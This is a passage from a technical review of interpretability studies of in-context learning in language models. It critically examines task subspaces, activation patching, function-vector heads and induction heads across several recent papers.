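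They also measured the cosine similarity between states for the same relation and demonstrations in different formats. Finally, they replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random, unrelated tokens and compared the resulting states with the clean ones.

| Part of the state | Clustering by relation | Clustering by format | Similarity across formats | Similarity after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
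| Full state | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Complement | 0.022 | 0.173 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The subspace retains information about the relation and discards the wording of the prompt, so it does not store only superficial features. But a subspace of answer directions should also be stable across formats and cluster by relation, because the capital of Peru is Lima in every format and the answers to one relation usually resemble each other.

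The similarity after corruption is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues describe the subspace as a denoised version of the task information because it changed less than the rest of the state. However, random answers remove the relation from the demonstrations, so a representation of that relation should change substantially. Some of the similarity may come from information that both prompts share, such as the query or an answer the model can guess without useful demonstrations. A small change can also have a large effect on the output even when cosine similarity is high.

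Tang and colleagues also added noise to the state on questions that the model had answered correctly. Noise within the subspace, about twice as long as the state, reduced accuracy to just over 20%. Noise of the same length in the complement, or spread across the whole state, left about two thirds of the answers correct. This is good evidence that the model depends on the subspace in ordinary runs, which the patching tests alone do not show. The noise test doesn't identify what the subspace represents, because noise in directions that encode the answer would also cause errors so close to the output.

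In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues gradually replaced ten relevant demonstrations with examples from other domains and tracked how closely the task direction inside the subspace matched the projection of the correct answer's unembedding vector. The match weakened as accuracy fell, with a correlation of 0.787. They interpret this as the inferred task drifting away from the right one. But they used the answer's own vector to represent the right task, so the test measures movement away from the answer.

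They also varied the number of demonstrations for eight relations, using 50 different sets for each. They subtracted the state without demonstrations and plotted the difference within the subspace. These differences became more consistent as the number of demonstrations rose from one to four, but only slightly more so from four to ten. Their linear theory predicts that an estimate of the task would converge in this way. However, the states would also become more consistent if the model were converging on an answer.

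Tang and colleagues interpret the late effect of patching as a sign that scattered information about the task becomes compact in later layers. Their evidence comes from estimating a separate subspace at each layer and repeating the relation swaps. In the middle layers, replacing the full state started to work, but replacing only the subspace had less effect. In later layers, replacing the subspace worked almost as well as replacing the full state.

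Their interpretation is plausible, but this pattern could also result from how they constructed the subspace. If middle layers represent the relation along directions unrelated to answer words, a method that searches for answer-related directions will miss them and succeed only once the model has started to choose an answer.

The timing in a similar model fits this alternative. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) tracked the logits of competing answers in Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that contradicted a known fact. The logits hardly changed over the first 15 layers, rose slowly until layer 20 and then grew faster, much like the recovery in Tang and colleagues' layer sweep. About half of their final value appeared in the last layer. The answer may therefore be only partly formed at layer 30, although these figures come from the logit lens, which is unreliable in early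 layers.

### What the complement adds

The complement restored nothing in the main factual test but did much better in another experiment. Tang and colleagues took the change in state that demonstrations produced and added either its subspace part or its complement part to a run without demonstrations. The table gives approximate percentage accuracies on the factual task.

| | One demonstration | Twelve demonstrations |
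|---|---|---|
| Full model | 55 | 75 |
| Subspace only | 51 | 66 |
| Complement only | 39 | 58 |

Accuracy from patching the subspace reached its maximum with four demonstrations, while the full model continued to improve. Accuracy from patching the complement rose 19 points between one and twelve demonstrations. If accuracy without demonstrations was 40%, as in the main test, then at twelve demonstrations the subspace recovered 74% of the full model's gain and the complement recovered 51%. These figures sum to 125%, which suggests that either part alone was enough for some queries.

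The comparison is uncertain because the full model scored 75% here but 66.0% in the main test, although both used twelve demonstrations. Tang and colleagues also describe the main test's baseline inconsistently. They define it as a run with corrupted demonstrations but later call its 40.0% accuracy a zero-shot result, which would mean no demonstrations.

If the baseline had no demonstrations, the two experiments made nearly the same change to the model, and it is hard to see why the complement added nothing in one and reached 58% in the other. If the baseline had corrupted demonstrations, the complement may have had nothing useful to add because a corrupted prompt still shows the format and often the kind of answer. A prompt with no demonstrations shows neither. The silhouette scores support this explanation, since the complement clusters by format and hardly at all by relation.

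The 78.8% is therefore more plausibly measured against the corrupted baseline. If so, it describes recovery from inconsistent demonstrations rather than the full benefit of having demonstrations. The figure for the full benefit would be closer to the 74% estimated from the second experiment, and it would fall further as the prompt grew beyond four demonstrations.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the remainder involves calibration (the model's preferences among answers), details of individual entities and, in translation, lexical and decoding factors. They ran no experiments to separate these possibilities or measure how much each contributes.

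Decoding alone can't explain why the subspace patch does worse than the full-state patch, because the same final layers and unembedding process the state in both cases and only the complement differs. Anyone who attributes the gap to calibration or lexical effects would therefore have to identify something in the complement that changes the choice of word, and explain why in translation it has almost no effect unless the subspace is also clean.

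## Subspaces in word-definition, addition and classification tasks

Tang and colleagues looked for directions that match answer words, which makes it hard to tell whether their subspace carries the task. Three other studies chose their subspaces differently. In one, the model names a concept from its definition; in another, it adds a hidden number; and in the third, it classifies texts. Each found a subspace that was enough to produce most of the model's performance. But the subspaces range from a few dimensions to 1,180, and only the addition study clearly separates the task from the answer.

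### Naming a concept from its definition

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions paired with words, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin" and "a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele", followed by a new definition. Llama-3.1 70B named the right concept for 75% of definitions after one demonstration and for 88% after 24.

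From about the middle of the network onwards, the states at the last position varied along similar directions from layer to layer. To isolate what persisted, Xu and colleagues used generalised canonical correlation analysis, which compares several sets of measurements of the same items. Here the items are concepts, and each layer from 38 to 79 supplies one set. The method minimises

Σₗ ‖G − XₗWₗ‖²

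Each row of Xₗ holds one concept's state at layer l. G gives each concept r coordinates that all the layers share, and Wₗ specifies where to find those coordinates at layer l. The columns of G must be perpendicular unit vectors, which rules out setting G and every Wₗ to zero.

Suppose the first entry of the state is 5, 1 and −6 for three concepts at layer 40, and the third entry has the same values at layer 60. The method treats these two entries as one shared coordinate, even though their positions differ. It discards an entry whose values at layer 40 have no counterpart in other layers. It never uses the model's output.

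To choose r, Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the concepts separately in each layer, which leaves only chance agreement between layers. They repeated this 500 times and kept each shared coordinate that aligned better across layers than its shuffled counterpart in 95% of the repetitions. This gave 1,180 dimensions for Llama-3.1 70B.

The subspace's 1,180 dimensions are 14% of the 8,192 in the residual stream, but that is not low relative to the dataset. The states for its 1,854 concepts can span at most 1,854 dimensions, and the subspace has almost two thirds of that maximum. Every prompt demonstrates the same task, and within a run the states differ only because the definitions at the end differ. The 1,180 dimensions therefore describe differences between concepts. They give no information about r, which in the theory of Tang and colleagues counts the ways in which tasks differ.

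The patching experiments used 24 demonstrations and three kinds of corruption, each of which replaced one part of the prompt with mismatched text of the same length.

| Corrupted part | Highest recovery | Approximate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the demonstrations | 90.9% | 40 |
| Words in the demonstrations | 87.8% | 40 |
| Definition in the query | 98.2% | 42 |

These rates are shares of the lost log-probability, so they cannot be compared directly with the 78.8% that Tang and colleagues reported for factual questions, which is based on accuracy.

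When only the query is corrupted, the patch has to supply the concept, so the 98.2% is good evidence that the subspace carries it. Xu and colleagues found further support for this by taking the difference between two concepts' states in one prompt, rotating it to fit the subspace of a prompt with different demonstrations, and adding it there. At the best layer, this raised the log-probability of the new concept relative to the old one by 17.1, for concepts they had not used to fit the rotation.

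The other two rates are harder to interpret as evidence about in-context learning, because the two runs share a query and the patch may just copy the answer, as in the factual tests. Recovery from corrupted demonstrations declined in later layers and dropped sharply at layer 79. Patching the full state at that layer would restore almost everything, so most of what the subspace patch missed there must lie in the complement.

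Xu and colleagues tried subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions, and recovery kept rising with size, so 1,180 is not a natural boundary either. The directions beyond 1,180 were less consistent across layers and demonstrations, but they still helped restore the answer.

### What redundancy implies for necessity

Xu and colleagues also deleted the subspace at single layers in clean runs. This did the most damage around layers 44–45 and 77–78, where the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1. If the logarithms are natural, a fall of exactly 1 would reduce a probability of 90% to 33%, which is serious damage but far from a total failure. When they deleted the complement instead, performance stayed close to normal until the last layers.

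One explanation is that the complement holds a second copy of some of the information. Another is that attention heads after layer 44 restore the missing information by rereading the demonstrations and the query, which are intact at all earlier positions in a clean run. The heads could not do this in the corrupted runs of the patching experiments, because the text there is mismatched.

"Necessary" could therefore mean necessary at one layer or necessary throughout the model. The results show that the model can partly do without the subspace at one layer, but not that it can do without it altogether. A stricter test would delete the subspace at every layer from 38 onwards, so that nothing could restore it. If the model still named the right concepts, the information would have to be in the complement. Repair also weakens the opposite test, which keeps only the subspace at one layer. Later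 layers may rebuild whatever is lost with the complement, so good performance on this test does not prove that the model never needs the complement.

Deleting the subspace did less harm when the prompt had more demonstrations. Xu and colleagues interpret this, together with the improving results when only the subspace was kept, as more robust reliance on the subspace. On its own, the smaller effect of deletion suggests the opposite. It would also fit the repair explanation, since a longer prompt gives later heads more tokens to attend to.

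In smaller models, the chosen subspace had less of an advantage over random subspaces of equal dimension, and in Qwen2.5-3B the random ones often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models spread the information more widely. But the method selected 1,537 of the 2,048 dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B, so a random subspace of equal dimension copies on average 75% of the squared length of any difference between two states, compared with 14% in Llama-3.1 70B. Part of the contrast between large and small models may therefore arise because random subspaces are a much stronger baseline in the small model.

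### Adding a hidden number

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, chose a task that avoids the confusion between task and answer. Each prompt has five demonstrations of adding the same number k, such as "5 → 12" and "20 → 27", followed by a query such as "31 →". k cannot be inferred from the query alone, whereas a query such as "Peru" already suggests a few likely relations. Values of k ranged from 1 to 30 and inputs from 1 to 100. Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of the prompts correctly.

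To find the attention heads that carry k, they built a function vector for each k from 100 prompts with different queries, giving every head a weight. They inserted this vector about a third of the way through the network and trained the weights so that the model gave the right answer. A penalty pushed the weights towards zero, and only 33 of the model's 1,024 heads kept a substantial weight. Summing the outputs of these heads gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for the 33 heads ranked highest by Todd and colleagues' earlier method.

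Many of the 33 heads probably convey only that the answer should be a number. To check, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's output for a particular k with its average over all k, which removes the information about k and keeps everything else. Three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, carry most of the information about k. Six directions per head account for 97% of the variance across the 30 values of k.

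| Source of information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 87% |
| Vector from 33 heads | 85% |
| Vector from 33 heads, with k only in three | 79% |
| Same vector, with k in six dimensions per head | 76% |
| Five demonstrations, with k removed from the three heads | 43% |

Three six-dimensional subspaces preserve 87% of the original accuracy, though together they span at most 18 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Without information about k, the model would almost never be right, so measuring recovery relative to that baseline would give almost the same percentage.

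This is stronger evidence for a task subspace than the late patches in factual questions and translation. The vector is an average over prompts with different queries, so it cannot contain the answer to any one of them, and the model has to combine k with a new input. The held-out results also support a task subspace. On five values of k not used to train the weights, the weighted vector scored 87%, compared with 92% for ordinary prompts.

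Removing k from the three heads in ordinary prompts halved the accuracy, to 43% (last row of the table), while removing it from random sets of three other heads among the 33 almost never had a noticeable effect. Guessing k would give an accuracy far below 43%, so other heads must also supply k. The three heads also overlap, since one of them alone gave 85% accuracy when its output was multiplied by six.

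Hu and colleagues also traced where the heads get their information by projecting each earlier position's contribution to a head's output onto the six-dimensional subspace. The largest contributions came from the answers in the demonstrations. In an example prompt with a different k in each demonstration, each answer's contribution pointed most strongly to that demonstration's own k. The subtraction that yields k must therefore happen before layer 13, at the positions of the demonstrations, and the subspace carries only the result.

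The contributions are correlated with one another. Hu and colleagues measured the strength of the signal at each of the five answers and calculated the correlations between all ten pairs. For the strongest head, the negative correlations summed to about −2.0 and the positive ones to 0.3. The lowest possible sum for all ten pairs is −2.5. They interpret this pattern as self-correction, in which later demonstrations compensate for errors in the signal from earlier ones. The linear attention models described earlier have no such process because they only add up the demonstrations. However, the correlations do not show that an error in an earlier signal causes the change in a later one.

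The result is much weaker outside the Llama family. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 91% of ordinary prompts correctly, but its accuracy was 29% using a vector with k in only three heads, and only 61% even using a weighted sum over all heads.

### How a linear subspace can hold a circle

Hu and colleagues plotted the heads' outputs against k and saw waves. A linear transformation of the six dimensions gave directions whose values closely followed waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with a period of 10 repeats whenever k increases by 10, so its value depends only on the last digit of k.

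Two such waves can trace a circle. Suppose a plane in the residual stream represents k by the point

(cos(2πk/10), sin(2πk/10))

As k increases from 0 to 10, this point moves in ten equal steps around a circle and returns to its starting point. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 share the point (−0.31, 0.95).

The plane is still a linear subspace, but the model uses only ten points in it, and those points do not lie on a line. Averaging the points for 1 and 9 gives (0.81, 0), which points towards 0 instead of 5. A subspace patch works whatever shape the points make, because it copies both coordinates. A high recovery rate can therefore show which plane matters without showing how the model encodes numbers in it.

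A later layer can read the digit with dot products. The dot product of the points for k and a candidate digit j is cos(2π(k − j)/10), which is highest when j is the last digit of k. The table shows these scores for k = 13 and how they change when a parity direction is included, which adds 1 if k and j are both even or both odd and subtracts 1 otherwise.

| Candidate digit | Circle only | Circle and parity |
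|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The circle alone gives the right digit a lead of 0.19, and adding parity increases this to 0.69. Slower waves distinguish numbers with the same last digit. For instance, cos(2πk/50) is 0.93 for k = 3, −0.06 for k = 13 and −0.97 for k = 23.

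Hu and colleagues tested this division of labour by intervening on the heads. When they kept only the four directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the strongest head, the model usually got the last digit right, even when the full answer was wrong. When they removed those four directions, errors in the last digit accounted for almost all the wrong answers. Removing the parity direction alone made little difference. They suggest this is because parity is easy to guess. The circle also makes the parity direction redundant, since the last digit already determines whether a number is even.

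Only one of the three main heads in Qwen-2.5-7B had this periodic code. The other two behaved differently for 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30, possibly because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama has one token for each number in this range.

### Filtering out the other tasks

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that demonstrations mainly remove information from the state, whereas function vectors add to it. The paper proposes that the state contains the answers to many possible tasks, and that the demonstrations remove the irrelevant ones. For example, after "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the task was to give the person's gender.

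To test whether removal can help, they placed a filter at the last position of prompts without demonstrations:

h′ = (hW₁ + b)W₂

W₁ reduces the state h, written as a row, to r numbers, and W₂ maps these back to a full-length vector. The constant b has r entries. Cho and colleagues trained only the filter, on 2,048 labelled examples, and blocked the last position from accessing earlier ones in all later layers. Most of their results are for Llama 3.2-1B, whose states have 2,048 dimensions. A filter with r = 2 already improved accuracy significantly.

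In SST-2, the model must label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 4.5% without demonstrations and 87.4% with eight. A trained filter raised it to 88% with no demonstrations. The 4.5% is low because the model had to produce the exact label from its whole vocabulary, so it does not show that the model failed to recognise sentiment.

Deleting a coordinate removes the variation between queries along it, while adding the same vector to every state preserves that variation. Suppose a state has two coordinates, sentiment s and topic t, and the logits are s for "positive", −s for "negative", t for "film" and −t for "book". A favourable film review has the state (1, 3) and a favourable book review has (1, −3), while the unfavourable ones are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Without intervention, the model names the topic every time. Deleting t leaves (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the model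 labels the sentiment of all four reviews correctly. No single added vector can achieve this. If it lowers the score for "film", it raises the score for "book", and if it raises the score for "positive" enough to win, the model labels unfavourable reviews "positive" too.

The trained filter does more than delete directions from the state. The constant b adds the same vector to every state, and W₂ can steer the result towards any words. When Cho and colleagues changed the labels to "A" and "B", retraining only W₂ gave 84% accuracy, while retraining only W₁ gave 0%. The filter is therefore close to a small classifier that extracts the sentiment and writes the label. Its success shows that a few directions of the state contain the sentiment, but not that demonstrations work by removing the other directions.

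Ordinary prompts provide better evidence for that claim. Cho and colleagues applied a filter with r = 8 to states from prompts with demonstrations and divided the total variance after the filter by the total variance before it. In later layers, this ratio rose with the number of demonstrations and levelled off at the same point as accuracy. Adding one fixed vector to all the states would not have changed their variance, so a fixed task direction cannot by itself explain the rise. But models can also perform the task by means other than removal. Instructions that named the possible labels raised Llama 3.2-1B's average accuracy over six datasets from 1% to 24%, with almost no change in this ratio.

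### Blocking the heads that filter

Cho and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible. They set each head's output to zero, measured how far the variance ratio fell, and called those with the largest effect "denoising heads". Few of these were induction heads, which copy labels from the demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy (%) with eight demonstrations for the intact model, then without the denoising heads, then without the same number of random heads.

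| Model | Right label among the demonstrations | Right label absent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 73.4 / 56.5 / 69.0 | 14.5 / 1.1 / 10.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 80.5 / 75.1 / 79.7 | 21.7 / 7.5 / 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 76.4 / 70.3 / 76.4 | 23.5 / 11.6 / 26.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | 78.9 / 77.5 / 78.1 | 48.7 / 37.5 / 46.3 |

Removing the denoising heads does proportionally much more damage when the right label is absent from the demonstrations, because the model can't compensate by copying it. Cho and colleagues conclude that in-context learning rests almost entirely on copying and denoising, but accuracy fell to nearly zero only in the smallest model. They searched only some of the layers in the other three models, so they may have left further denoising heads in place. Setting a head to zero also deletes everything else it writes, so the experiment tests the importance of the heads more directly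 than the importance of denoising.

At the last position, the denoising heads attend mainly to the query, and in sentiment tasks to words that express an opinion. Cho and colleagues suggest that task information in the last position's state determines which words the heads select. If so, removal and addition could work together, with a function vector supplying the task information and the heads using it to filter the query.

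### Where the studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that a limited set of directions can support most of the performance, and that disabling the subspace or its associated heads usually leaves some performance intact. The differences in dimension don't conflict much, because the subspaces separate different things. In classification, one direction is enough to distinguish positive from negative. In addition, thirty values of k fit into six dimensions per head because their digits repeat, but the names of 1,854 objects in the word-definition task don't follow a regular pattern.

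In principle, a plane could hold any number of concepts as points on a circle, but with many concepts the points would be too close together to tell apart reliably. With ten points, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.81. With 1,000 points, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.99998, so very little noise could change the answer. The subspace for the task can therefore be small even if the subspace for the answers is much larger.

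The studies conflict on naming capitals. Xu and colleagues found that patching the persistent subspace restored most of the lost performance on this task in Llama-3.1 70B. Cho and colleagues could not train a filter of any size that did better than the model given no demonstrations. They argue that classification discards most of the input, while naming a capital requires preserving the country's identity. A filter did help with naming people's professions, where many inputs share an answer, which supports their argument.

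The filter's dimension cannot fully explain the failure, because a wide enough filter could leave the state unchanged. The training, or the loss of access to earlier positions, may have contributed. The filter also has to produce the answer from a state computed without demonstrations, whereas a patch copies a state computed with them. For capitals, the demonstrations may therefore lead the model to compute something new that no filter could extract from the original state.

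## Evidence from other token positions and attention heads

Hu and colleagues found that in the addition task, the model computes the hidden number at the answer positions in the demonstrations, so a subspace patch at the final position intervenes only after that step. Intervening on other positions and the attention heads that connect them helps show what such a patch misses.

### Replacing the states at the demonstrations

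Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, looked for information about the task in the model's activations at the demonstration tokens. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, prompts with five demonstrations of one of eight simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters or labelling its sentiment. From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activations at the last token of the last demonstration. At the first token of the query, its accuracy rose from 12.5% (chance for eight tasks) to 83.3% at layer 12.

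They then averaged the state at one of these positions over ten prompts for a source task and inserted the average at the same position in a prompt for another task. The model never switched to the source task, whichever layer they used. Deleting the state at the last demonstration token in layer 14 also did not hurt performance on the original task. The state was therefore not necessary for performing the task, even though the classifier could identify the task from it perfectly.

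Cheng and Zhang conclude that replacing any single state fails to switch the task, but their sweep over layers covered only the last demonstration token and the first query token. They also tested a separator, which they place between those two tokens, but only at layer 14. Hendel and colleagues switched the task for most queries by inserting task vectors at the last token before the answer. The 0% result shows that the task can be readable at a position where replacing the state has no effect, but not that this is true of every position.

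Adding noise to the first query token in layers 0 to 14 removed 53–100% of the model's accuracy, so Cheng and Zhang call the query position necessary. But the noise also hides the query itself, such as the word "cat" when the task is to capitalise it, so accuracy would fall even if the position held no information about the task.

Replacing several states at once worked better. Cheng and Zhang took a prompt that demonstrated repeating a word ("cat cat") and replaced states at layer 8 with states from the capitals task. The table shows how often the model then produced capitals ("CAT") instead of repeating the word.

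| States replaced | Switched to capitals |
|---|---|
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| Outputs in the demonstrations | 94% |
| Inputs in the demonstrations | 0% |
| Last demonstration only | 0% |

At this depth, the model evidently gets the task from the demonstrations' outputs, which agrees with what Hu and colleagues found for addition. The patch copied all 3,072 entries of the state at about 19 positions, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the task needs.

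The 96% is 48 of 50 queries for one pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7%. Their full results for replacing all demonstration tokens average 12.3%, with only ten queries per pair, and the model never switched tasks in 43 of the pairs. Some of the successes may not be real switches. Patching from a capitalisation task into a number-doubling task scored 100%, but capitalising a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that copied the query would score the same.

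The method also worked in three other small models. The rates for the pair in the table were 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% in Llama-3.2-1B and 40% in Gemma-2-2B, again with ten queries each. With only ten queries, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

Cheng and Zhang propose that the output positions store a template for the form of the answer. Patching between "5" and "five" as the format for counting letters failed completely, while patching between the sentiment labels "positive"/"negative" and "good"/"bad" worked for 95–100% of queries. But templates don't explain the whole pattern. The best pair switches the model from a two-word answer to a one-word answer, whereas patching from sentiment labels into antonyms worked for only 6% of queries, even though both are single words.

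On three pairs that transferred well, replacing all of the outputs' tokens switched the task for 90% of queries, while replacing only ten switched it for 10%. Cheng and Zhang infer that every output position contributes something necessary. However, the tokens they didn't replace still demonstrated the old task, and the model may have followed those. A test in a prompt without competing demonstrations would distinguish between the two explanations.

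For the pair in the table, the success rate fell from about 96% at layer 8 to about 30% at layer 12 and about 10% at layer 16. Replacing the demonstrations' states at these later layers has little effect, presumably because attention heads have already moved the relevant information to later positions.

### Task information just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined the fixed tokens of the prompt, including the last one before the answer. Each demonstration had the form "Q: true A: false", with "A" starting a new line. They copied the state at "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" or the final colon to the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion.

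In most tasks, the state at the final colon made the model perform the task, while the other states had almost no effect. Yet linear classifiers could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated from nearly all of those other states. Differences in vocabulary probably helped, but the classifiers were also accurate on nine tasks that used the same kinds of word lists. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the task passively throughout the prompt and forms a usable representation just before it has to answer.

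Their main test does not fully separate what a state contains from how the model can use it at that position. When they moved states between positions, the state from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task at the final colon. In Qwen3, the state from the final colon also had some effect at other positions. Usable information about the task is therefore concentrated at the final colon but not confined to it.

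How much the passive task information at other tokens overlaps with the usable information at the final colon depends on the task. In Gemma 3 27B, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on states from the other tokens and tested them on states from the final colon. The classifiers were perfect on most tasks and 74.5% accurate on tasks such as reversing a list or choosing its first and last words. When the researchers kept only the 20 directions along which the final states varied most, accuracy stayed almost perfect on the first group but fell to 34.8% on the list tasks. A small subspace chosen by variance can therefore omit information that distinguishes reversing a list from shifting it. This test measured only what a classifier could read, so whether the model itself uses those 20 directions remains unknown.

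With more demonstrations, the vector from the final colon generally became more effective, as did ordinary prompting. In Gemma 3, two of the 14 tasks were exceptions, one counting the colours among three words and the other counting the fruits. Ordinary prompting improved on these tasks with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single inserted state may not be able to start.

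They also tested answers with several parts. In one task, the model had to give the antonym of the first word, the capital of the second and the French translation of the third, so "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector at the colon could support the entire answer in some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a list, but only the first part of the answer in tasks that mixed operations.

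The later parts of the answer depended on the commas between its words. Li and colleagues inserted the state from either the final colon or the matching comma of a prompt with demonstrations. The table gives next-word accuracy, averaged over the mixed tasks.

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
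| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

Accuracy was at most 1.6% for words after the next one, so each comma seems to supply the instruction for only one word, much like the separate steps of the car records that Tikhonov and colleagues studied. The accuracies are still lower than those for a single task, and Li and colleagues think the full instruction may be spread over the colon and the comma.

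When a task has a one-word answer, the final prompt position can receive all the information the model still needs. It receives only part of that information when the answer is longer, and the model draws on the demonstrations again before producing each later part of the answer. The main subspace experiments scored single words or first tokens, so their recovery rates are probably weak evidence about longer answers.

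### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Attention heads carry information about the task from the demonstrations to the final position. The first heads that researchers linked to in-context learning were induction heads. If a text contains "lamp seven" and later "lamp" again, an induction head at the second "lamp" attends to "seven" and raises its score as the next word. The head can find "seven" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied information about "lamp" into the state at "seven". The two heads together form an induction circuit.

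Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads drive most in-context learning. They found that small models became better at using context at the point in training when these heads appeared, and that removing the heads made the models worse at it. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) write in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that people widely cite this timing as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning more broadly.

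Copying alone cannot complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". At the last colon, an induction head would attend to the tokens after the earlier colons and raise the scores of "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are both wrong. Copying is more useful in classification, where the right label has usually appeared in the demonstrations.

Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning another way, by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. This measure can rise when a model gets worse. In their experiments, removing most of the other heads increased it, apparently because the model could no longer predict some tokens in the normal way and the context could then help more.

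In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, using 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They identified induction heads by giving each model a random string of 50 tokens followed by a copy of it, then measuring how strongly each head attended, at each token in the copy, to the token that came next in the original string. They identified function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in the demonstrations, replacing one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

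The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score shared no heads in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt removed 1–20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over all the tasks. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, particularly in the larger models. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

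That last effect mostly disappeared when they kept any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads was about as harmful as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that weren't strong induction heads still caused a large loss. On the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though less so as models grew. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from measuring different abilities.

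Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours function-vector heads in this comparison. They chose these heads for their contribution to correct answers but chose induction heads by where they attend, so removing the function-vector heads should hurt performance more. Using separate tasks to select and test the heads guards against choosing heads that matter for only one set of tasks, but it doesn't remove this asymmetry. The result supports the claim that ordinary copying isn't essential to these tasks more strongly than it shows how completely function vectors explain them.

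Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, around the time that accuracy with demonstrations began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training. Many of them had first behaved as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. They also consider that some heads may perform both functions and only seem to switch because their attention becomes more varied.

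### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

In a classification task, the model has to recognise which labels are possible and learn which label belongs to which input. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by Yang, Cho and Inoue, assigns these jobs to different heads. Let a be a head's output at the final position, let u_y be the unembedding row for label y, and let P be the projection onto the subspace that the rows for all the labels span. The two scores are

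recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average of a·(u_correct − u_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

where the average runs over the wrong labels. The recognition score is high if the head writes strongly into the label subspace, even if it favours no label in particular. The learning score is high if most of what the head writes there separates the right label from the others.

Suppose the right label has the row (1, 0, 0) and the wrong one (0, 1, 0). A head that writes (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of 4.24 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 2) has a lower recognition score, 1.41, but its learning score is also 1.41, the highest possible in this example.

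Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion weights on seven datasets, using eight demonstrations. In Llama-3-8B, they removed the top 3% of heads of each kind. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, which capped accuracy at that level. Without the learning heads, the share of valid labels fell by only about 10% but accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but was much worse at choosing the right one.

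Yang, Cho and Inoue then changed the prompts to disrupt task learning and task recognition separately. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, there was no mapping left to learn, and removing the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. The second result shows that the recognition heads matter mainly for the original label words, so other heads must have recognised the new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that recognition heads form a general foundation across tasks, although the top recognition heads did overlap more between datasets than the learning heads did.

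Removing induction heads had nearly the same effect as removing recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only about the top 50% for learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that induction heads mainly help the model recognise the labels, as we would expect from heads that copy earlier answers regardless of which one fits.

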